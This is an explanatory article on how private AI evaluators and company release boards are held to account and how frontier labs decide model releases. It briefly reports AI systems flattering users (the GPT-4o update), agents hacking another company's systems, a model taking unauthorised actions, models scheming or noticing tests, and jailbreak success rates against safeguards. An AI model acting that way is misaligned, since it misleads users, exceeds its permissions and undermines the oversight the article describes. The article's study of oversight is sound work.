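# Accountability and legitimacy of private AI auditors and company release boards

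## What are private AI auditors and company release boards?

A private AI auditor is an organisation outside an AI company that checks the company's claims, systems or practices and reports a conclusion. A release board is a committee, or sometimes a single officer, inside an AI company that recommends or decides whether a model may be released to the public or used by the company's own staff. Both matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged, in a document that President Trump unveiled, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the document signalled that there would be no regulation for now. No law required developers to use outside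 evaluators, and the EU's AI Act only recommends it.

The field is small. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed it as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user, that a few developers accounted for most of the activity, and that confidential one-off contracts set the terms. A handful of names recur:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and reviews companies' own arguments about risk.
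- Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research group that studies and tests how AI systems behave.
- SecureBio is a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology.
- AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) works on standards for auditing frontier companies. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works there.
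- The AI Evaluator Forum is the evaluators' industry group. Its voluntary standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation.

Two public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release.

### Testing, reviewing, auditing, certifying, approving

People in AI use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. Older industries have a stricter vocabulary. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, takes this vocabulary from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000.

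In that vocabulary, testing means determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. A test report contains the resulting data but no statement that the thing is acceptable. SecureBio is testing when it measures a model's skill in biology. AI researchers usually call this an evaluation, though Brundage and colleagues use that word more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of a model or of the organisation that runs it.

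Reviewing a company's risk argument is a different job. The reviewer starts from a written claim, such as that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon, and checks whether the tests, assumptions and reasoning support it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls this "holistic review". METR did this kind of review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck, a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. He thinks the skills differ so much that it is not obvious any one organisation should do both, and he finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* and similar papers combine them.

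An audit, in the ISO sense, determines how far someone has fulfilled "specified requirements". Brundage and colleagues use a looser definition, under which verifying a company's claims can also count. The difference matters because the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that frontier capability evaluations had no technical standards. Without an outside standard, an auditor can only hold a company to what the company has written, usually its safety framework, which is the published policy on which risks it measures and what it will do at given levels of capability. Brundage and colleagues concede that auditing in the full sense they define, which requires deep access to private information, did not yet exist when they wrote. They count METR's sabotage review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

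Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process, system or person meets the requirements. When the manufacturer makes the statement itself, it is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. A frontier company's announcement that its new model satisfies its own framework most closely resembles such a declaration. Carnahan and Phelps note that industries generally use these declarations where a fault would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist, or where someone can pull the product from the market. It isn't safe to assume that a frontier model meets the first of these conditions.

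Since a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, US law has required a public authority to approve a new drug before it goes on sale. The release of a frontier model is approved by the company itself.

Of these five activities, only approval binds the company by its nature, though the company can still rewrite the rules its board follows. Tests and reviews only provide information, and so do audits and certificates unless a law or contract makes something depend on them. US law, for example, bars the sale of radio transmitters without a certificate from a private body that the Federal Communications Commission has approved. Frontier AI has no equivalent, and the Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments complement internal governance and do not replace it.

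The standard also sorts checks by who makes them. A first party provides the thing being examined, a second party has an interest in using it, and a third party is independent of both. A company's safety team and release board are first parties, a bank that tries out a model before buying it is a second party, and METR is a third party. Some arrangements don't fit these categories well. For example, the Frontier Model Forum lists one function of third-party assessment as adding expertise or staff when the developer's own team runs short, which looks more like first-party work done by outsiders. An assessor from outside the company can also still be biased, and the standard's 2020 edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment*, lists independence and impartiality as separate terms.

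### One model from training to release

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers commonly test what a model can do. If it crosses a danger threshold, they add safeguards, test those, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a company has just finished training a model called Larch. Each step below depends on someone's judgement.

1. The company's safety team picks the tests. Its framework calls for safeguards if Larch can give novices "substantial" help towards a biological weapon, and the team has to decide what substantial means. It settles on questions about laboratory protocols, betting that hands-on technique is what stops most novices.
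2. Larch scores just under the line. The team can call that a pass or keep testing. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift a model's results, so the margin may mean nothing.
3. The company chooses an outside evaluator, and decides what it may see and for how long. The evaluator then has to decide whether the terms are good enough. SecureBio faced this with OpenAI's Astra model: it agreed to five business days and got four, when AEF-1 says that at least 20 are often necessary. It cut the scope of its assessment.
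4. The evaluator finds that Larch does help novices, at least in the test. How strongly should it word that? Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make such results informative outside the setting of the test, and evaluators worry that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them.
5. The company trains Larch to refuse dangerous requests and hires specialists to break the safeguard. They manage it in three days. The team must decide whether three days of expert effort is protection enough.
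6. The team writes a risk report, its argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An outside reviewer agrees with the conclusion but thinks the evidence thin on one point, and has to judge whether that is a footnote or a reason to object.
7. The release board reads all this and weighs the remaining risk against the benefits of release, perhaps with a rival's launch a week away. It approves. Nothing that the evaluator or the reviewer wrote could have stopped it.
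8. The company publishes a system card, the report that accompanies a release, and chooses how much of the outsiders' work to mention. Some real system cards leave out the evaluators' names. A fortnight later the company updates Larch, and someone must judge whether the old findings still apply.

### Who can hold them to account?

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens deliberately defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about EU institutions, but the elements of his definition apply more generally.

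Publishing information, such as a system card, does not meet this definition on its own, because no particular forum has to examine it. Bovens distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information by the possibility of consequences, even if none follow. The consequences can be soft, such as bad publicity or a finding that another body can act on. For example, an ombudsman with no power to punish may report to a parliament that has it.

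Larch's evaluator was a forum of this weaker kind. It could ask questions and form a judgement, but any consequences depended on customers, investors or officials, who saw only what was published. Bovens allows the duty to explain to be self-imposed, as in voluntary audits, so the evaluation could still count as accountability even though it was voluntary. But he also holds that the actor must not be free to give whatever account it likes. A company that picks its evaluator, sets the deadline and chooses what to report is close to having that freedom.

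The evaluator is also an actor, and it is hard to name the forum that questions it. The release board answers to the chief executive or the directors, who are all inside the company. People whom Larch harms have no role in either relationship.

### What would make their decisions legitimate?

Accountability in Bovens's sense mostly looks back at what an actor did. Legitimacy concerns whether a body should have the power to decide. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, looks for reasons why people could have a moral duty to obey decisions they dislike, and finds two in Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Government *by* the people means that decisions come from the preferences of those they bind. Political scientists call this input legitimacy, and it rests on authorisation and participation. Output legitimacy, or government *for* the people, means that decisions solve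 problems in the common interest.

Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy to input and output legitimacy. It concerns the quality of the process in the "black box" between input and output, including whether that process is accountable, transparent, efficient and open to consultation. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, argue that even an excellent process cannot make up for bad results or a lack of citizen participation, though a bad process can discredit both. Scholars often assume, by contrast, that good results can offset weak participation, or the reverse.

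These are theories of government, but they seem relevant to release boards because a board's decisions can affect people who had no say in them. Scharpf worries about this mismatch between the people who choose and the people who bear the effects, and his example is German interest rates that may put people in France out of work. Similarly, a release board in San Francisco that accepts a small chance of a pandemic accepts it for people in Jakarta too. A firm needs no mandate to sell a kettle, which mostly endangers its owner. Schmidt and Wood cite studies that already apply throughput legitimacy to private governance.

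By this measure, release boards and private evaluators are weakest on input because no electorate or legislature chose them. California's 2026 law, which lets the state designate private bodies to assess AI systems, would provide some authorisation.

Discretion, the freedom to use judgement where no rule settles the case, makes matters worse when nobody has published the criteria. People cannot authorise a rule they cannot read. A forum has no standard for judging the company's reasons, so it may accept a fluent explanation as readily as a sound one. If Larch does no harm, outsiders cannot tell whether the board was careful or lucky. These problems do not mean that discretion should be removed. Brundage and colleagues regard professional judgement as indispensable in financial auditing, and they warn that companies may game the criteria auditors use. But a company can keep its test questions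 secret and still publish the threshold, the name of whoever applies it, and the reasons for the decision.

### The case for private bodies

Brundage and colleagues argue against leaving this work to governments because frontier models change quickly and take specialist knowledge to examine, and most governments struggle to hire and keep people who have it. Much of the evidence, such as trade secrets or details of how a model might help a weapon-maker, also has to stay confidential, so somebody must read it on the public's behalf. Financial auditors already work this way, and the embedded-evaluator agreements of 2026 bring outsiders into AI companies with access much like an employee's. A private field also divides power, since the state that regulates AI and uses it for national security would not be the only judge of its safety. Governments accept at least part of this argument. The International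 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which joins nine countries and the EU, calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption.

Of these arguments, the one from divided power is the hardest to answer, because a bigger government budget would not address it. Secrecy calls for an inspector the company can trust, but a civil servant could fill that role. Limited capacity is partly a matter of budgets, and the British and American institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. On speed, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A private evaluator may be able to work that fast, but a public one with legal powers might be able to demand more time.

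*Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for METR, Apollo, Transluce or AVERI, which stand to gain from more auditing. Even so, the paper rejects a purely private system. It recommends that public authorities set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise auditors, and enforce consequences for negligent or misleading audits.

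## How do company boards decide whether to release a model?

At most of the leading companies, the chief executive or a few senior managers make the final decision on releasing a model, with advice from the people who examine the safety evidence. Directors or trustees can sometimes stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that providers keep discretion at key decision points and that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of their safety decisions.

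### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from several departments, does the first review. It advises the company's leadership, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and picks the chair.

Before a covered model is released, staff run automated tests on it and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The group then decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, has not crossed it, or needs deeper study, such as laboratory experiments or testing by outside evaluators. It bases this decision on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not on test scores alone.

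If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. In unclear cases, it also decides whether the framework covers a model. This may be its most important power, because a model outside the framework doesn't have to go through any of these steps.

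The group sends its conclusions about a release to OpenAI's leadership as recommendations. The chief executive decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk, and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI says explicitly that the group has no ability to "filibuster". The rule has some merit, because a committee that could block a launch by failing to meet could easily be used to delay it. But the rule also lets a chief executive in a hurry skip the review, and then only the directors could object.

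The group may also see work by outsiders. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's preparations for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI worried that someone would retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks, so it simulated that retraining itself. Outside assessors reviewed the method and recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and gave its reasons for rejecting the rest. For GPT-5, specialists tested their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, and scored how much it would help a novice. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company also planned a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders.

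For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and the reasoning behind its decision, redacted where it thinks necessary. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, but the public could read the whole system card without learning that the group had advised against release.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update for the Paris AI summit that the committee itself can delay a release until the company resolves any safety concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024 and left that September. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department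 at Carnegie Mellon University, then became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under Californian and European law. For the EU, it assigns oversight of the most serious risks to the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the models there. It mostly refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for release decisions.

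### What the attorneys general require of OpenAI

American state attorneys general supervise charities, and a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. The company therefore needed two attorneys general not to object when it restructured its commercial arm in October 2025: those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both agreed not to object, subject to conditions. Delaware published its conditions in a statement of no objection, and California signed a memorandum of understanding that covers most of the same issues.

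The Safety and Security Committee must remain a committee of the Foundation, not of the commercial company. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair must be a Foundation director and may not be a company director, but can attend the company's board meetings and receive the information its directors receive. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of stockholders. The Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, did not sit on the company's board.

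This is a change from the Preparedness Framework, under which the committee reviews decisions and the full board can reverse them. OpenAI had given the committee its power and could have taken it back, but that power is now part of a commitment to two public officials. The committee still doesn't have to approve each model, so a release goes ahead if the committee does nothing.

The rule about overlapping directors does little to separate the two boards. At the time of the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and two directors who sat only on the Foundation's board would still be a small minority of it. Directors may also hesitate to oppose a chief executive after what happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he was back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. When the Associated Press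 asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, he declined to say, citing confidentiality. People outside OpenAI therefore cannot judge whether the committee uses its powers.

### Anthropic

Anthropic relies on two officers instead of a committee. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release or development plans that follow from it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, also approves individual deployment decisions, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of possible violations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the post in 2024 from Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder, according to the trade website AI Productivity.

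The main document that the chief executive and the other officer consider is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff draft it, ask colleagues to look for gaps and weak methods, and usually seek comments from trusted outsiders. The two officers approve the report, then send it with their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors.

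Risk Reports are not tied to model releases, so Anthropic can release a model between two reports. If it finds that model significantly more capable than the ones it has already analysed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis. The policy therefore does not require the board or the Trust to decide on an ordinary release.

The one exception is for marginal risk arguments, in which a company argues that its model adds little danger because rivals' models pose much the same risk anyway. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as an additional oversight commitment for special cases. A veto is sensible here because this is the argument a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use. But the executives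 whose report it is will presumably judge whether the argument played a major role, and so whether the veto applies.

The Trust gained further powers in April 2026. According to the company's log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), the trustees may now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Outside review is compulsory only when both the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for a reader to meaningfully assess the conclusions.

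Anthropic's staff are a further check. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. A report of a breach must go to at least one board member if it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

Commentators have doubted how much such rules restrain the two officers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments, because it depends on whether the company has a "strong argument" and the company can change the text at any time. He still counts the veto points for executives, board and Trust among the parts that matter most. In 2023, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term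 Benefit Trust* doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. The changes of April 2026 partly address that doubt. The trustees can now get an independent opinion that the executives did not ask for, and they comment publicly at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Unlike OpenAI's committee, they have no general power under the policy to halt a release. Their strongest power is choosing directors, which works slowly and could hardly stop an imminent launch.

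### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind comes closest to having a release board that decides. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* names three internal bodies that may review its most capable models: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Co-founder Shane Legg leads the first, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice-president Helen King chair the second. If a model has reached one of the framework's danger levels, the reviewers receive a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company may make the model generally available only after the appropriate body finds the case adequate.

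On paper this is a veto, a power OpenAI's advisory group lacks. But Google's own managers hold it, and the framework did not specify which of the three bodies rules on a given model. Google's publications have also lagged behind its decisions. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later.

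Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a "leadership team" decides whether to release a model. Research and product teams assess the remaining risk, with other reviewers joining as needed. The leaders then approve the release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Under Microsoft's framework from the same month, staff send test results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, who decide or delegate the decision. Staff must argue in the recommendation that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

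xAI, now part of SpaceX, described the thinnest structure. Its framework of August 2025 proposed "risk owners", individual employees responsible for one area of danger each, and set up no board. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, xAI answered that it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question.

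The table sets the arrangements side by side. The last four rows rest on frameworks from 2025.

| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Who else can stop a release | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, which leadership appoints | Chief executive or a designate | Safety and Security Committee; the board | System card with reasons for major releases |
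| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if a marginal risk argument plays a major role | System card; Risk Report every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind | Councils of senior managers | The same councils | None named | Model card |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | None named | Model card or safety report |
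| Microsoft | Staff who prepare a recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | None named | Model documentation |
| xAI | Risk owners for each area | Not specified | None named | Model card |

### The Deployment Safety Board

Critics of self-regulation tend to regard such bodies as a formality. The best evidence against this view would be a board stopping a release that the chief executive wanted, but no clear case has become public. The closest case involves a board that no longer appears in either company's framework, and it is also the best evidence for the critics' view.

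Microsoft and OpenAI once ran a Deployment Safety Board, with representatives of both companies, which had to approve any model above a certain capability before it was deployed. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without asking the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, described the episode to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that a small test had used it, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

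OpenAI's directors, who were supposed to oversee all this, learned of the breach by chance. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), an employee stopped a director who was leaving a long board meeting and asked whether the directors knew about the breach in India, which Altman had not mentioned.

Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that same winter that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork, which showed approval for only one. This suggests that the joint board did not simply approve everything it reviewed. The process failed because Microsoft could launch a test without the joint board, and the directors depended on the chief executive to tell them what it had decided. Neither company announced any penalty for the breach.

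### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's procedures failed in a different way on April 25, 2025, when the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas, and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI published an unusually frank account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well in the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

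The Safety Advisory Group tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, so it was not set up to catch this problem. Ten days before the update, OpenAI published a version of the framework that no longer covered persuasion, and said it would monitor persuasive effects, including those on users' emotional well-being, by other means. The decision to release the update never came before the group, so even full independence would not have let the group change it.

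OpenAI has since changed its launch rules, promising to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and trial users are happy. Testers who raise concerns, as some did in April 2025, therefore have a better chance of prevailing. However, OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update because of public ridicule, which depended on users easily noticing the flattery. Few users would notice and publicize it if a model quietly became better at helping people make weapons.

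### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general release because the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first.

Anthropic chose about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The reasoning is understandable, because repairing a flaw in Linux or a web browser protects many people. But the choice also decided who would get a head start against attackers, and several of the chosen organisations were Anthropic's investors, customers or competitors. Anthropic described the kind of organisation it wanted but didn't publish criteria that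 an excluded hospital or water company could use to check whether it qualified.

Anthropic stated in the model's system card that the restriction did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. One of the most cautious release decisions by any frontier company therefore came from its managers' judgement rather than its published procedure for such decisions. This may show that the company does more than it has to under its rules, but those rules would not have stopped different managers from releasing the model to everyone. That June, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

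### OpenAI's Astra

A written threshold affected how OpenAI handled its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

By then OpenAI was dealing with an accident in which AI agents running a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also began to monitor all use of Astra that involved tools. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent of the computing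 power of the workloads it monitors.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It at first restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It released the rest of the model that month and describes it as the most capable model it had broadly deployed (OpenAI, 2026).

The rating brought stricter security and monitoring, and OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to put them in place, so it is hard to call the rating a formality. It is less clear how much of the delay was due to the framework, because the Hugging Face accident would probably have forced some of it anyway.

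The public also doesn't know who at OpenAI made the decisions, or whether anyone disagreed. The company's posts of 18 August and 1 September use "we" throughout and do not mention the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the Safety and Security Committee. Nor do they explain how anyone concluded that the safeguards were "sufficient". In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, against 59 per cent for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but about one attempt in twelve still got through. Other safeguards back up the refusals, so this figure alone doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

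### Anthropic's training delay and release pause

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The return to normal work therefore depended on meeting those criteria rather than on a date.

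Anthropic made its decisions of November 2026 without an accident to prompt them. On the 30th its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also stopped general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse, and would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied by January. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on its successors' capabilities. It moved more than 100 people from capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

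These steps have commercial drawbacks. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Less than two weeks earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

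Still, the November decisions show only that a chief executive chose restraint, not that anyone could have imposed it on him. Amodei announced them, and the policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it sees fit, so it could also resume without asking anyone outside the company. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes left with no choice by circumstances. On that view, a good decision in November is weak evidence that the next one will be good, particularly once outside shareholders have a say.

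In the same essay, Amodei asks for a law under which government agencies or authorised third parties would test models and could block those that pose an unacceptable risk. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, replied that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but does not discuss how to align the officials who would have the power to block models.

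## By what criteria do auditors and boards judge?

The leading AI companies have publicly described the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. They have mostly not published which tests show that a model has such a capability, what score would count, or how certain the decision-maker must be. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

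Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was closer to a rulebook. It fixed the interval between rounds of testing, named some of the tests, and set a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. A year later Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late, replaced some of the named tests, and run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It also had no method that could confirm the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses had done minimal damage to safety, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. From October 2024, staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. There are good reasons for this change, since a fixed list of tests can miss a new danger or go out of date within months. But an argument is harder to check than a deadline, because only an expert with access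 to the evidence can tell whether it is too weak.

### What the thresholds say

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and the table gives High, the lower one.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI (High) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
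| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain them and use them | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds "expected harm at severe scale" |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
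| Automated AI research | Could replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Equals a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", or full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI |

Anyone applying the words "significantly", "meaningful", "sufficient" and "substantially" has to decide how much is too much. Applying Google's phrase about expected harm takes even more judgment, because expected harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, and no test of a model measures either.

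Words like "assistance" and "uplift" also need a baseline. If the baseline is what people can already do with last year's models, each new model adds only a little, and the combined increase over several years could exceed any threshold without a single model crossing it. OpenAI therefore uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023.

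That threshold for novel weapons also shows that companies can make vague terms more precise. The threshold is whether a model could stand in for one of a "small number" of world-leading specialists on a "well-resourced team". According to the footnotes, the small number might be hundreds, the team might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, and the weapon could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Two experts could still disagree about a given model, but they would be applying roughly the same criterion.

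OpenAI and Anthropic set such different thresholds for automated research that their ratings are not comparable. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the first model with that rating that it had released outside the company, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic had not declared any of its models over its own threshold in August, but this does not mean that OpenAI was ahead. OpenAI's High level corresponds to a good research assistant for every employee, which is a much lower bar than Anthropic's threshold of a doubling of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical level is higher than Anthropic's threshold, and includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping that up for several months.

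Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The new policy that took effect two weeks later had no such threshold, so Anthropic removed it at about the time it was losing the ability to show that its models were below it. Anthropic gave a different reason for the rewrite, which was that one company cannot control the risk from a whole industry. It also replaced some of the old triggers with regular Risk Reports, which may well give outsiders more information.

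### Room to change the rules or depart from them

Once a model crosses a threshold, auditors and boards must also judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's policy recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, but Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It separately lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its protections against weapons-related misuse at least as strong as they are now.

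The policy binds Anthropic to the stricter standard in two situations. If it has a highly capable model (one over the automated-research threshold) and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make the strong argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make the argument, it must match their overall level of protection. The policy requires no delay in a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the case people worry about most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. The reasoning is that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. That may be right, but this approach makes the standard depend on private estimates of what other companies are about to do.

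OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. The announcement is valuable because outsiders would at least know that the standard had changed. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework was vaguer, stating that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

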